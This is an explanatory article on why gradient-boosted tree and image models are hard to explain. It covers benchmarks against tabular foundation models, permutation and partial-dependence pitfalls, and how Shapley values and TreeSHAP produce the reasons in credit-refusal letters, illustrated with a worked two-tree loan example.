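# Black-box machine learning beyond language models: how boosted trees and vision networks decide, and why their decisions are hard to explain

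## What these models are and what makes one a black box

A machine learning model is a black box when the people who use it, or who are subject to its decisions, cannot determine the reasons for its output. The cause may be the model's size, its owner's secrecy, or both. Many automated decisions about people come from models that don't process language, though public attention now goes mostly to chatbots and other text generators. Banks and public agencies score applications with models that use tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like a spreadsheet. Hospitals and police forces use models that analyze images, such as X-rays or photographs of faces. The tabular models are often gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and the image models are nearly always neural networks.

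### Learning from labelled cases

Boosted trees and vision networks are both trained by supervised learning, which fits a model to past cases whose outcomes are known. Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and has a table with one row for each of 50,000 past appointments. The columns the model may use are called features: the patient's age, the number of days between booking and visit, and the number of appointments the patient missed in the last two years. Another column holds the label, which is 1 if the patient missed the appointment and 0 if the patient came. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to shrink the gap between its outputs and the labels. If long waits help predict missed appointments in the table, the model learns this without anyone writing a rule for it.

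For a new appointment, the trained model gives a score, say 0.45, which the clinic reads as a 45% chance that the patient will not come. The clinic turns this score into a decision by choosing a threshold, which is not part of the model. If it double-books every slot with a score above 0.40, this patient may arrive to find the slot taken. With a threshold of 0.50, the clinic would not have double-booked the slot.

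A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no comparisons. *A Review of Interpretability Methods for Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Gonçalves and de Carvalho, 2025) describes how a case moves through one. The case starts at the root, and each node compares a feature with a cutoff and sends the case down one of two branches, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The clinic's tree might first check whether the patient has missed two or more appointments, and then whether the booking is more than 21 days old. If 400 past appointments met both conditions and ended in the same leaf, and patients missed 180 of them, the leaf gives 0.45. The path from root to leaf fully explains the score, and a receptionist could read it out to a patient.

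One small tree usually predicts crudely, so practitioners combine many into an ensemble. In bagging, they train each tree on its own sample of the data, then average the outputs or take a vote. In boosting, they train the trees one after another, each on the errors that the earlier ones left. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are three common boosting programs. The ensemble predicts better than a single tree, but there is no longer one path a person can read to explain the prediction. With 1,000 trees, a patient lands in 1,000 leaves, and the score depends on the total of those leaves' values.

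A neural network for images receives a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes on the results. Many networks begin by sliding small filters across the image (convolution). The last layer gives the score. Training sets the weights, and there may be many millions of them. Formally, every pixel is a feature, like age in the clinic's table, but Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that a single pixel gives a person no useful clue to the model's decision.

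### How to tell a good model from a bad one

The usual measure for models that output a score is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For the clinic's model, an AUC of 0.75 means there is a 75% chance that a random patient who missed an appointment has a higher score than a random patient who came. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) uses the AUC as its main measure for loan defaults because it needs no threshold. The AUC doesn't measure whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. If the clinic halved every score, the AUC would stay the same because the order of the patients wouldn't change, but scores that had been accurate probabilities would now be half what they should be.

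An AUC also depends on where the test cases come from. Developers commonly hold back a random part of their data for testing, so the test patients come from the same clinic and the same years as the training patients. Purucker, Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, argue that the split should match the intended use. A model meant for hospitals that supplied no training data needs a grouped split, which puts all of a hospital's patients in either the training set or the test set. On two datasets that called for a grouped split, they tried a random one instead, and the ranking of the competing models changed substantially (the rank correlation was 0.49 on one and 0.60 on the other, where 1 means the same order). External validation applies the same idea to a finished model by testing it on data from a place or time that played no part in building it. Such a test is needed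 because part of a model's AUC may come from local conditions, such as a clinic's bus timetable, that don't hold elsewhere.

### Whether boosted trees still lead in 2026

For years boosted trees were the default choice for tabular data, but pre-trained tabular networks now compete with them. The best known are the TabPFN models from the company Prior Labs. The developer trains such a network once, mostly on artificial tables. The clinic would then feed in its whole table of labelled appointments together with the new ones, and the network would output the predictions in one pass, without further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the company's report on an earlier version, states that TabPFN v2 was the first of these networks to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks, with tables of up to 10,000 rows.

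The most watched benchmark is *TabArena* (2025), which began with 16 models on 51 datasets and found several neural networks level with boosted trees or ahead of them. The gap has since widened. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) reports an Elo rating of 1866 for the company's new model on those 51 datasets, compared with 1404 for LightGBM, 1394 for CatBoost and 1352 for XGBoost, each in its strongest form, with tuned settings and several versions combined. Elo reflects how often one model beats another; on the usual scale, a 400-point lead means winning about ten comparisons in eleven. These are Prior Labs' own figures, and some of the benchmark's maintainers work for the company.

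But Elo counts wins and ignores margins, which are modest here. Baesens and colleagues ran 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults and got a mean AUC of 0.764 for TabPFN-3 and 0.750 for CatBoost, the best of the conventional models. The lead was larger when data were scarce. On nine of the datasets, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700 and CatBoost 0.677 when each dataset was cut to 750 loans, compared with 0.763 and 0.754 at 30,000 loans. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, an error that AUC doesn't measure. CatBoost overestimated it by an average of 1.27 points. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similarly modest lead outside credit, with TabPFN averaging 0.854 and XGBoost 0.828, out of a possible 1, across 49 datasets.

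Purucker and colleagues compared 11 models on 142 datasets, and at least one pre-trained network won or tied on about 70% of them. Tuned boosted trees and conventionally trained neural networks did better mainly on tables with more than 100,000 rows and in tests on unseen groups, such as a new hospital or country. Prior Labs says that TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed the gap, but that tuned conventional networks still lead on large and grouped data and on predictions about later periods. Results on medical records also vary by dataset. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that XGBoost beats TabPFN-3 on two collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU. TabPFN-3 scores higher on smaller diabetes and heart disease datasets, but by less than the error margins.

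Boosted trees are no longer the most accurate models on small and medium tables, and tree models don't always lead on large ones. But Gonçalves and de Carvalho describe tree ensembles as widely used in research and industry, and Baesens and colleagues still call boosting the standard way to build a highly accurate credit scorecard, often with a separate explanation method added. The licence on the free TabPFN-3.5 weights prohibits production use, so a bank would have to pay for it. Switching would not make the bank's credit refusals any easier to understand, because TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters and each prediction also depends on the table of past cases.

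### Three sources of opacity

Size is only one reason why people cannot follow a model. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, Jenna Burrell separates three reasons that people often confuse. The first is secrecy, when a company or state hides how a system works, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the score. The second is lack of training, since most of the people these systems affect understand little code or statistics. The third is the computation itself, which may be too large for anyone to follow or may proceed in steps that match no human concept.

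The remedy depends on which of these is at work. A court can order a company to disclose a formula, and a patient who cannot read code can ask someone who can. Neither step helps much when even experts cannot understand the computation.

Suppose the clinic replaced its model with a formula that gives three points for each missed appointment and one for a booking more than three weeks old. Anyone could follow that formula in a minute, but if the clinic kept it secret, it would still be a black box to a patient who lost a slot. TabPFN-3.5 is the opposite case. Anyone may download its 220 million weights for research and look up each one, but nobody could tell from them why one patient scored 0.45.

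Boosted trees and image networks are hard to understand for somewhat different reasons. Each comparison in a boosted model is simple, such as whether the patient booked more than 21 days ahead, but there are far too many to hold in mind. In an image network, even the individual steps are hard to interpret, because a weighted sum of pixel values may not correspond to anything a radiologist has a word for.

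A clinic that cannot trace a particular score is still responsible for explaining what data it used, how it tested the model and why it set the threshold at 0.40. People made those choices and can give their reasons, however large the model is.

### Kinds of explanation and who asks for them

An explanation can cover one output (a local explanation) or the whole model (a global explanation). "This patient scored 0.45 mainly because of three missed appointments" is local, while "Missed appointments raise the score more than any other feature, and age hardly affects it" is global. Neither type can replace the other, because a feature that hardly matters on average may have determined one patient's score.

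An explanation can come from the model itself or from a separate method. A readable model, which researchers call "inherently interpretable", is simple enough that a person can see how each feature affects the output, as with the single tree or the points formula. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. Mumuni and Mumuni note that even in a linear model, which only multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the weights become misleading when features are correlated. If older patients also tend to book earlier, the weight on age no longer shows what age contributes.

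The weak point of a post hoc explanation is faithfulness, meaning how accurately it represents what the model did with a given input. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that such an explanation may not match the real reason for the prediction. Suppose the clinic tells a patient that missed appointments caused the high score. If the score doesn't change when a technician sets the number of missed appointments to zero, but drops when the technician changes the postcode, the explanation was probably unfaithful, even if it sounded sensible. A faithful explanation may also sound absurd, because the model relied on something absurd.

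People want different things from an explanation of a model's decision. Mumuni and Mumuni list developers, regulators, managers and end users, but the list has no clear place for the person the model judges. That person needs the reasons for one decision, in ordinary words and with enough detail to contest it. For example, a patient might lose an appointment slot because the record shows three missed appointments, when the clinic itself cancelled two of them. The patient may also want to know what would have changed the outcome. A counterfactual explanation gives this information, such as that the patient would have kept the slot with one missed appointment instead of three.

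The operator, here the receptionist and elsewhere a doctor or a loan officer, has to decide whether to accept a score, often within minutes. A reason for the score helps if it shows that the score doesn't reflect something the operator knows, for instance that the patient has since moved next door to the clinic. Operators also need to know which patients the model tends to score wrongly, and no explanation of a single score contains that information.

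An auditor, who may be a regulator, a court's expert or a journalist, asks about the model as a whole: what data went into it, how it performed in external validation, and whether its errors affect some groups more than others. To answer these questions, the auditor needs the model or its outputs for many people, along with a record of what happened to those people afterwards. A thousand patients could each receive a faithful explanation of their own score without anyone noticing that the model scores patients from one neighbourhood too high.

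## How a boosted-tree model refuses a loan

A boosted model scores a loan application much as the clinic's tree scored an appointment, except that it adds up the outputs of many trees. With only two trees, a person can do the whole calculation by hand. The lender, the trees and the applicant in this example are invented.

The model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. It adds on the log-odds scale, where a score is the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. A score of 0 means an even chance, and a negative score means that repayment is more likely. Every applicant starts at -1.5, which is a default probability of 0.18, and two trees then move the score:

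- Tree A gives -0.6 if the applicant has fewer than two late payments. Otherwise it gives +1.2 if the debt ratio (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income) is at least 0.40, and +0.4 if the ratio is lower.
- Tree B gives +0.5 if the applicant's credit history is shorter than three years, and -0.3 if it isn't.

One applicant has three late payments, a debt ratio of 0.45 and a two-year credit history. Tree A gives +1.2 and tree B gives +0.5, so the score is -1.5 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.2. A score s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^-s), here 0.55. The lender refuses anyone whose probability is above 0.20, so it refuses this applicant.

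Tree A has three leaves and tree B has two, which makes six possible combinations:

| Late payments | Debt ratio | Credit history | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than two | any | three years or more | -2.4 | 0.083 | loan |
| fewer than two | any | under three years | -1.6 | 0.168 | loan |
| two or more | below 0.40 | three years or more | -1.4 | 0.198 | loan |
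| two or more | below 0.40 | under three years | -0.6 | 0.354 | refusal |
| two or more | 0.40 or more | three years or more | -0.6 | 0.354 | refusal |
| two or more | 0.40 or more | under three years | 0.2 | 0.550 | refusal |

The table is the whole model, so the refused applicant could use it to see what went wrong. The lender would have granted the loan if the applicant had made one late payment instead of three. Neither a lower debt ratio nor a longer history would have been enough alone, but together they bring the probability to 0.198, just under the threshold. The debt ratio matters only for people with at least two late payments, because tree A uses it only on that branch. The two features therefore interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

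### How the trees are learned

*Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced gradient boosting, the method that sets these cutoffs and leaf values. The training program starts by giving every past borrower the same score. It then measures the errors in the current scores, fits a small tree to those errors, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the scores, and repeats.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the model's error is usually measured by the logistic loss, which for one borrower is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The gradient is the rate at which this loss changes as the borrower's predicted log-odds of default increase. It equals g = p - y, where p is the predicted probability of default and y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. If p = 0.2 and the borrower defaulted, g = -0.8, so raising the log-odds would reduce the loss.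 If the borrower repaid, g = +0.2, so the log-odds should come down slightly. A tree fitted to these gradients groups borrowers for whom the current model errs in the same direction.

XGBoost, the program that Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, introduced, also uses the second derivative of the loss, h = p(1 - p), which measures how fast the gradient itself changes. Let G be the sum of g over the borrowers in one leaf, and H the sum of h over the same borrowers. If the leaf adds a value w to their scores, the loss changes by approximately Gw + ½(H + λ)w². Here λ is a penalty, set by the developer, that discourages large leaf values. The expression is smallest at

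leaf value = -G / (H + λ)

Suppose ten borrowers, each with p = 0.2, land in the same leaf, and six of them defaulted. The six defaults contribute 6 × (-0.8) = -4.8 to G and the four repayments contribute 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so G = -4. Each borrower has h = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so H = 1.6. With λ = 1, the leaf value is 4/2.6 = 1.54. A shift of 1.79 would have moved the prediction from 20% to the leaf's actual default rate of 60%. Without the penalty, the formula would have given 2.5, which overshoots because the formula is an approximation.

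The program doesn't add the full 1.54. It first multiplies the tree's output by a learning rate, often written η, which according to Chen and Guestrin limits the influence of each tree and leaves room for later trees to improve the model. At a learning rate of 0.05, the ten borrowers move up by 0.077, and their predicted probability goes from 0.200 to about 0.213. Most of the error remains, and later trees will have to remove it, which is one reason real models need so many. (The leaf values of trees A and B already include the learning rate.)

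The program must also decide where to split. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, the program's official tutorial, gives the gain from dividing one leaf into a left and a right leaf as

Gain = ½ × [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) - (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ) ] - γ

G_L and H_L are the sums of g and h over the borrowers who would go left, and G_R and H_R are the same sums for those who would go right. The developer sets γ, the penalty for adding a leaf, and a split isn't worth making if its gain before the penalty is less than γ. Suppose that five of the same ten borrowers have a debt ratio of at least 0.40 and all five defaulted, while only one of the other five did. The high-ratio group has G = -4 and H = 0.8, and the low-ratio group has G = 0 and H = 0.8. With λ = 1, the gain is ½ × (16/1.8 + 0 - 16/2.6) - γ, or 1.37 - γ. The new leaves would get the values 2.22 and 0. The second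 value is 0 because one default in five matches the 20% that the model already predicted.

Comparing all possible trees would take far too long, so the program builds each tree greedily, one split at a time. At each leaf it sorts the borrowers by each feature, computes the gain at every possible cutoff and keeps the best one. Developers often let each tree use only a random subset of the features, which Chen and Guestrin recommend to reduce overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that don't recur). When borrowers have no value for a feature, the program tries sending them left and then right, and keeps whichever direction reduces the loss more. It chooses the split with the highest gain, even if the lead is only a thousandth and a loan officer would find another split more sensible.

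### Why nobody can read a real credit model

The HELOC dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO is a common benchmark for credit models. It is small, with about 10,000 applications. *TIP* (2017) describes the data as anonymised applications by homeowners for a credit line of $5,000 to $150,000 secured on their homes, with a label recording whether the customer fell 90 days or more behind on payments within two years. In *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, Luzio (2026) trained a small XGBoost model on this dataset, with 300 trees of depth 4, so each path has up to four comparisons. A tree of that depth can have 15 comparisons and 16 leaves, so the whole model can have 4,500 comparisons and 4,800 leaves. For each applicant, the model makes up to 1,200 comparisons and produces 300 numbers, one per tree.

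Anyone with the file can print those 300 numbers, but they are hard to interpret one by one because most of them are corrections. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, point out that a leaf of the first tree roughly measures how much riskier its borrowers are than average, while leaves in later trees measure only the error that remains after the earlier trees. A leaf with a value of +0.03 in tree 212 may therefore contain very safe borrowers whose risk the first 211 trees slightly underestimated.

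The comparisons can also mislead. The HELOC data use negative codes where a value doesn't exist, and -7 can mean that the person has never been late. Sudjianto and Burakov gave the trees these codes as ordinary numbers. Since -7 is less than 12, a comparison such as "fewer than 12 months since the last late payment" would send someone who was never late down the same branch as someone who was late last month. Another comparison, further down or in a different tree, then has to separate them.

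The same feature also appears in many of the model's trees. Luzio compared a refused applicant, whose estimated chance of being a good customer was 0.151, with an accepted one at 0.733. Approval required 0.50. The gap between the two applicants was 2.734 in log-odds. The main difference was revolving burden, the share of available card credit in use, which was 81% for the refused applicant and 0% for the accepted one. Their paths first split on this feature in 75 trees, which together accounted for 2.260 of the gap. In another 43 trees, their paths first split on one of four other features.

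Paying off the cards and changing nothing else raised the refused applicant's score by 1.110, less than the 2.260 one might expect. By the log-odds formula, that gives a chance of about 0.35, which is still a refusal. The effects of changing each of the five features alone add up to 1.524, well short of 2.734. The rest depends on interactions, because an applicant who takes a different branch then faces comparisons that involve other features. Trees A and B show such an interaction on a small scale. For the refused applicant there, going from three late payments to one lowers the score by 1.8 and a lower debt ratio lowers it by 0.8, but the two changes together lower it by only 1.8.

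Luzio's calculation accounts for the gap exactly, up to rounding error, but this does not seem to refute the claim that boosted trees are black boxes. The calculation explains a difference between two people, and with another accepted applicant the paths would split in other trees and at other comparisons. It also attributes a tree's whole contribution to the one comparison where the paths split, even though later comparisons helped determine both leaf values. Luzio says the arithmetic has been verified but its usefulness to a compliance officer has not been tested, which seems fair.

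Another idea is to merge all the trees into one. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, looked for the smallest single tree that gives the same output as an ensemble for every possible input. They studied ensembles whose trees vote, and proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Even checking that a proposed tree always matches the ensemble is NP-hard. The ensemble's cutoffs divide all possible applicants into boxes. Adding one to each feature's number of cutoffs and multiplying the results gives the number of boxes. Trees A and B have one cutoff on each of three features, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 boxes. A model with 21 features and ten cutoffs on each would have 11 to the power of 21, or more than a billion trillion. Many neighbouring boxes share an output, so the single tree can group them, and Vidal and colleagues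 found the smallest tree for a number of real datasets. But that tree can still be far too large to read. Their upper limit on its depth is the sum of the original trees' depths, which would be 1,200 for Luzio's model.

Correlated features would make even a smaller model harder to explain. Card balance, credit limit and utilization (balance divided by limit) describe the same debt, and late payments tend to accompany all of them. If the random draw of features for one tree leaves out utilization, the program can split on balance instead. The choice of feature for a split can therefore depend partly on chance, and the effect of card debt is divided among several features. Sudjianto and Burakov measured the overlap on HELOC by estimating how well each of six groups of features separates defaulters from other customers. On their scale, the groups' separate scores added up to 1.83, but all six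 together scored only 1.32. The number and mix of a person's credit accounts scored 0.24 alone and 0.04 once the other groups were known.

Retraining would change the labels again. *An Overview of Recent Interpretability and Explainability Approaches for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2026) notes that minor changes in the data can alter the splits near the root, producing trees with a different structure that predict about equally well. In 2001, Leo Breiman named the existence of many different models with similar accuracy the Rashomon effect. He suggested combining the good models into an ensemble, but *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) objects that there may also be many equally good ensembles. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues see the effect as mostly good news in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), partly because some of the accurate models may be simple.

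An applicant near the threshold may be approved by one model and refused by another that performs about as well overall. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) warns that the output for one person can depend on arbitrary choices made during training. Sudjianto and Burakov trained XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost on simulated credit files, using the same tree depth and learning rate, and all three reached AUCs between 0.862 and 0.869. But at the same overall approval rate, LightGBM would have refused 13% of the applicants XGBoost narrowly approved, and CatBoost 18 to 22%. The main reason for a refusal varied less. When refused applicants were compared with the same approved applicants, the main reason matched XGBoost's for 94 to 97% of them.

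### Why global summaries do not give the reason for one refusal

Developers who cannot read the trees usually summarise them feature by feature over a whole dataset. These global summaries are good for checking a model, but a lender with a legal duty to give reasons needs a local explanation, which covers a single applicant's decision. Many lenders use Shapley values, which divide the applicant's score among the features. The most important feature in a global ranking may not be the reason a particular applicant was refused, though lenders may be tempted to cite it in the refusal letter.

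Split-gain importance adds up the gain from every split that uses a feature, across all trees. XGBoost reports it, along with a count of how often each feature is used, which *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) calls frequency. *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) ranked the features of an XGBoost model for home mortgages and found that the top three were the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio and the delinquency status, as people in the business would expect. That match is reassuring about the model, but the ranking is the same for every borrower and doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers scores.

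Suppose a second applicant to the invented lender also has three late payments and a two-year history, but a debt ratio of 0.20. The lender refuses this person too, at 0.354. If debt ratio ranked high among the model's features, a letter based on that ranking would give it as a reason for both refusals, even though the second applicant's ratio led to the better of the two leaves.

Correlated features make the ranking unreliable. When balance and utilization carry nearly the same information, the program picks whichever gives the slightly larger gain, and the other then has little to add. The importance of card debt may be assigned almost entirely to one of them or divided between both, and a slightly different training sample can change the division. A developer could conclude from the ranking that utilization hardly matters, even though the model depends heavily on card debt.

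Permutation importance measures how much a model's predictions get worse when a program shuffles the values of one feature among applicants. To test the debt ratio, the program gives each applicant the ratio of another applicant chosen at random, keeps all other features the same, and scores everyone again. The result is an average over people whose outcomes the lender knows. The lender can't calculate permutation importance for a single refusal, because the applicant never got the loan and there is no outcome to compare with the prediction.

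Shuffling also creates people who cannot exist. Someone with a balance of $16,000 and a limit of $30,000 uses 53% of the limit, but may come out of the shuffle with a utilization of 5%. The training data contained no such person, yet each tree still sends the case to some leaf, and the resulting errors count towards the feature's importance. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows the problem in the simplest setting, a linear regression with squared error, where the average importance is twice the squared weight of the feature times the feature's spread around its mean. The formula has no term for how well the other features could have replaced it.

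One remedy is to leave the feature out, train another model and see how much accuracy drops. This avoids creating impossible people, but it can miss features that matter. Sudjianto and Burakov show this with a dataset that contains the same late-payment indicator twice. Removing either copy doesn't reduce accuracy because the other remains, so both get an importance of zero, even though late payments predict default. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose other replacements, including a conditional version of the measure that accounts for the other features. They report that these reduce or eliminate the extrapolation, though the results are still averages over many people.

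A partial dependence plot, another tool from Friedman's 2001 article, draws a curve for one feature. To find its height at a debt ratio of 0.45, a program sets every applicant's ratio to 0.45, leaves their other features as they were and averages the scores. It then repeats this for other ratios. In the two-tree model, crossing 0.40 changes the score by 0.8 for applicants with two or more late payments and makes no difference to the rest. If 20% of applicants are in the first group, the curve has a single step of 0.16 at 0.40, which doesn't match the effect on any applicant. The refused applicant with a ratio of 0.45 would conclude from the curve that debt had hardly mattered.

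When features are correlated, a partial-dependence plot again includes impossible applicants, because setting everyone's utilization to 90% also sets it for those who owe almost nothing. Even without correlation, the plot still averages over everyone. *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* compared such plots for a model of bicycle rentals with separate curves for subgroups. The weekday patterns differed somewhat, probably because the plot had merged groups that behaved differently.

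An average can even give the wrong direction for a feature's effect on an applicant's risk. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit files in which a short credit history raises the risk at low utilization and lowers it at high utilization. They then examined weight of evidence, a standard summary in credit scoring that assigns each range of a feature one value for the whole population. In the cases where the length of the history carried real information about an applicant, that value had the correct sign only 28% of the time. Because they built the reversal into the data, the figure doesn't measure how common such reversals are among real borrowers. Boosted trees can learn a reversal like this whenever the data contain one.

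## Giving the applicant reasons with Shapley values

Lenders compute Shapley values for one applicant at a time, so the values can pick up effects that a summary over all borrowers averages away. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a reward among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee adapted the idea to machine learning in 2017 and called their method SHAP. As the tutorial *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* explains, features take the place of the players, and the reward is the difference between the applicant's score and that of a reference, which may be another applicant, a made-up profile or an average over many people.

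### Dividing one refusal among three features

The refused applicant in the two-tree example has three late payments, a debt ratio of 0.45, a two-year credit history and a score of 0.2 in log-odds. Suppose the lender compares this applicant with a borrower who has no late payments, a debt ratio of 0.30, a six-year history and a score of -2.4. The three features together then have to account for the difference of 2.6 between the two scores.

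A simple way to divide the gap is to start from the spotless borrower's record, switch one feature after another to the applicant's value, and note how far the score moves each time. The trouble is that the result depends on the order. If late payments switch before the debt ratio, they add 1.0 and the ratio then adds 0.8. If the ratio switches before late payments, it adds nothing, because tree A uses it only for people with at least two late payments, and late payments then add 1.8. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

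| Order of switching | Late payments | Debt ratio | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| late payments, ratio, history | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| late payments, history, ratio | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| ratio, late payments, history | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| ratio, history, late payments | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| history, late payments, ratio | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| history, ratio, late payments | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Average** | **1.4** | **0.4** | **0.8** |

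The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) - v(S) ]

S runs over every set of features that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. v(S) is the score of a hybrid record that takes the features in S from the applicant and the rest from the reference. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For late payments there are four such sets: the empty set (change 1.0, weight 1/3), the ratio alone (1.8, weight 1/6), the history alone (1.0, weight 1/6) and both together (1.8, weight 1/3). The weighted sum is again 1.4.

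### The choice of reference picks the reasons

Suppose the lender compares the same applicant with a borderline borrower who passed with a default probability of 0.198. This borrower has two late payments, a debt ratio of 0.30 and a six-year credit history. The gap shrinks to 1.6. The debt ratio and credit history each get 0.8, and late payments get 0, because two and three late payments fall on the same side of tree A's cutoff.

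A letter based on the spotless borrower would give late payments as the main reason for the refusal, while one based on the borderline borrower would not mention them. If the lender averaged the two sets of attributions, it would get 0.7 for late payments, 0.6 for the ratio and 0.8 for the history, making credit history the largest. All of these calculations are correct. The reasons for the applicant's worse score depend on which borrower the lender uses for comparison, because the applicant differs from each in different ways.

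The same thing happens with larger models. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated credit files, one refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. They first compared this applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, and delinquency contributed most to the gap. They then compared the applicant with people who had narrowly passed despite delinquency histories more like the applicant's. These people used 27% of their available credit on average, and revolving credit became the leading factor, although the model and the applicant's record had not changed.

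### What would have changed the decision

The table of the two-tree model showed that late payments were the only feature that could have reversed the refusal if changed alone. Yet they are also the only feature with an attribution of zero in the comparison with the borderline borrower.

The sizes of the attributions are also a poor guide to what a change would achieve. In the comparison with the spotless borrower, late payments get an attribution of 1.4, but going from three late payments to two would not change the score, and going from three to one would lower it by 1.8.

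Counterfactual explanations answer this question directly. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines the strong form as the smallest change that puts the applicant on the other side of the threshold. Programs usually search only near the applicant's record and return some case there with a different outcome, so a smaller change might also have been enough.

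Finding the "smallest" change also requires a way to compare changes in different features. For the refused applicant, one counterfactual removes two late payments, and another lowers the debt ratio by just over 0.05 and adds a year of credit history. Someone has to decide how many percentage points of the debt ratio count as much as one late payment, and different answers will give different explanations. The applicant may care more about which changes are possible. Nobody can undo a late payment, but this person could pay off some debt, wait a year and apply again, provided the lender hasn't changed the model or the threshold in the meantime.

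### How TreeSHAP makes the calculation fast

The formula requires the score of every hybrid record, and the number of records doubles with each added feature. Three features make eight records, and 21 make 2,097,152. For most kinds of model, programs therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of the records. Kernel SHAP, for example, fits a weighted linear regression to the sampled records' scores. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018 and extended in 2020, uses the structure of the trees to compute the values exactly for tree models.

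Two facts make this possible. The Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of the Shapley values of the single trees, so the program can treat each tree separately. Within a tree, a leaf matters only for the few features on its path. Take a leaf with value w. Let a be the number of features for which only the applicant's value leads to the leaf, and b the number for which only the reference's value does. A hybrid record ends up in the leaf if it takes all of the a features from the applicant and all of the b features from the reference. Counting the orders in which this happens gives

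- w × (a - 1)! b! / (a + b)! for each of the a features
- -w × a! (b - 1)! / (a + b)! for each of the b features

If neither value of some feature leads to the leaf, no hybrid can reach it and the program skips it.

In tree A, with the spotless borrower as the reference, the leaf worth +1.2 requires the applicant's values for both late payments and the ratio, so each feature gets +0.6. The leaf worth +0.4 requires the applicant's value for late payments and the borrower's ratio, so late payments get +0.2 and the ratio gets -0.2. The leaf worth -0.6 requires only the borrower's value for late payments, so late payments get +0.6. The totals are 1.4 for late payments and 0.4 for the ratio, as before. Luzio's credit model has at most 4,800 leaves, with up to four features on each path, so a computer can process them all for one applicant and one reference almost instantly.

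This is the interventional version of TreeSHAP. With several references, it repeats the calculation for each and averages the results. The older, path-dependent version has no explicit reference. When it reaches a comparison on a feature that is not yet in the set, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training borrowers who took it.

The two versions give different results when features are correlated. Suppose 20% of the training borrowers had two or more late payments, and that half of this group, but only 20% of all borrowers, had a debt ratio of at least 0.40. Once the applicant's late payments are in the set, the path-dependent version uses a 50% chance of a high ratio, because it counts only the borrowers on that branch. The interventional version, with all training borrowers as references, uses 20%. The debt ratio gets 0.24 in the path-dependent version and 0.36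 in the interventional one, while late payments get 1.28 and 1.16. An advantage of the interventional version for a refusal letter is that the lender can choose the references and name them. In the path-dependent version, the comparison group depends on how the program built the trees.

The interventional version can create impossible records, as shuffling does in permutation importance. The observational version instead fills in the missing features only from people who resemble the applicant in the known ones. This avoids most impossible records but can give a share to a feature the model never uses if it is correlated with one the model does use. Günther and colleagues add that the averages it needs are much harder to estimate, which is why most people use the interventional version.

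### From attributions to a refusal letter

US lenders must tell a refused applicant the principal reasons, and a letter has room for only a few. In 2022, Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing them, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe the procedure in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The lender groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors that an applicant can understand. It chooses an approved reference profile and divides the log-odds gap between the applicant and that profile among the factors, switching all of a factor's features together. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the letter. A two-reason letter to the refused applicant in the example would list late payments and a short history if the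 reference were the spotless borrower, and debt and a short history if it were the borderline borrower.

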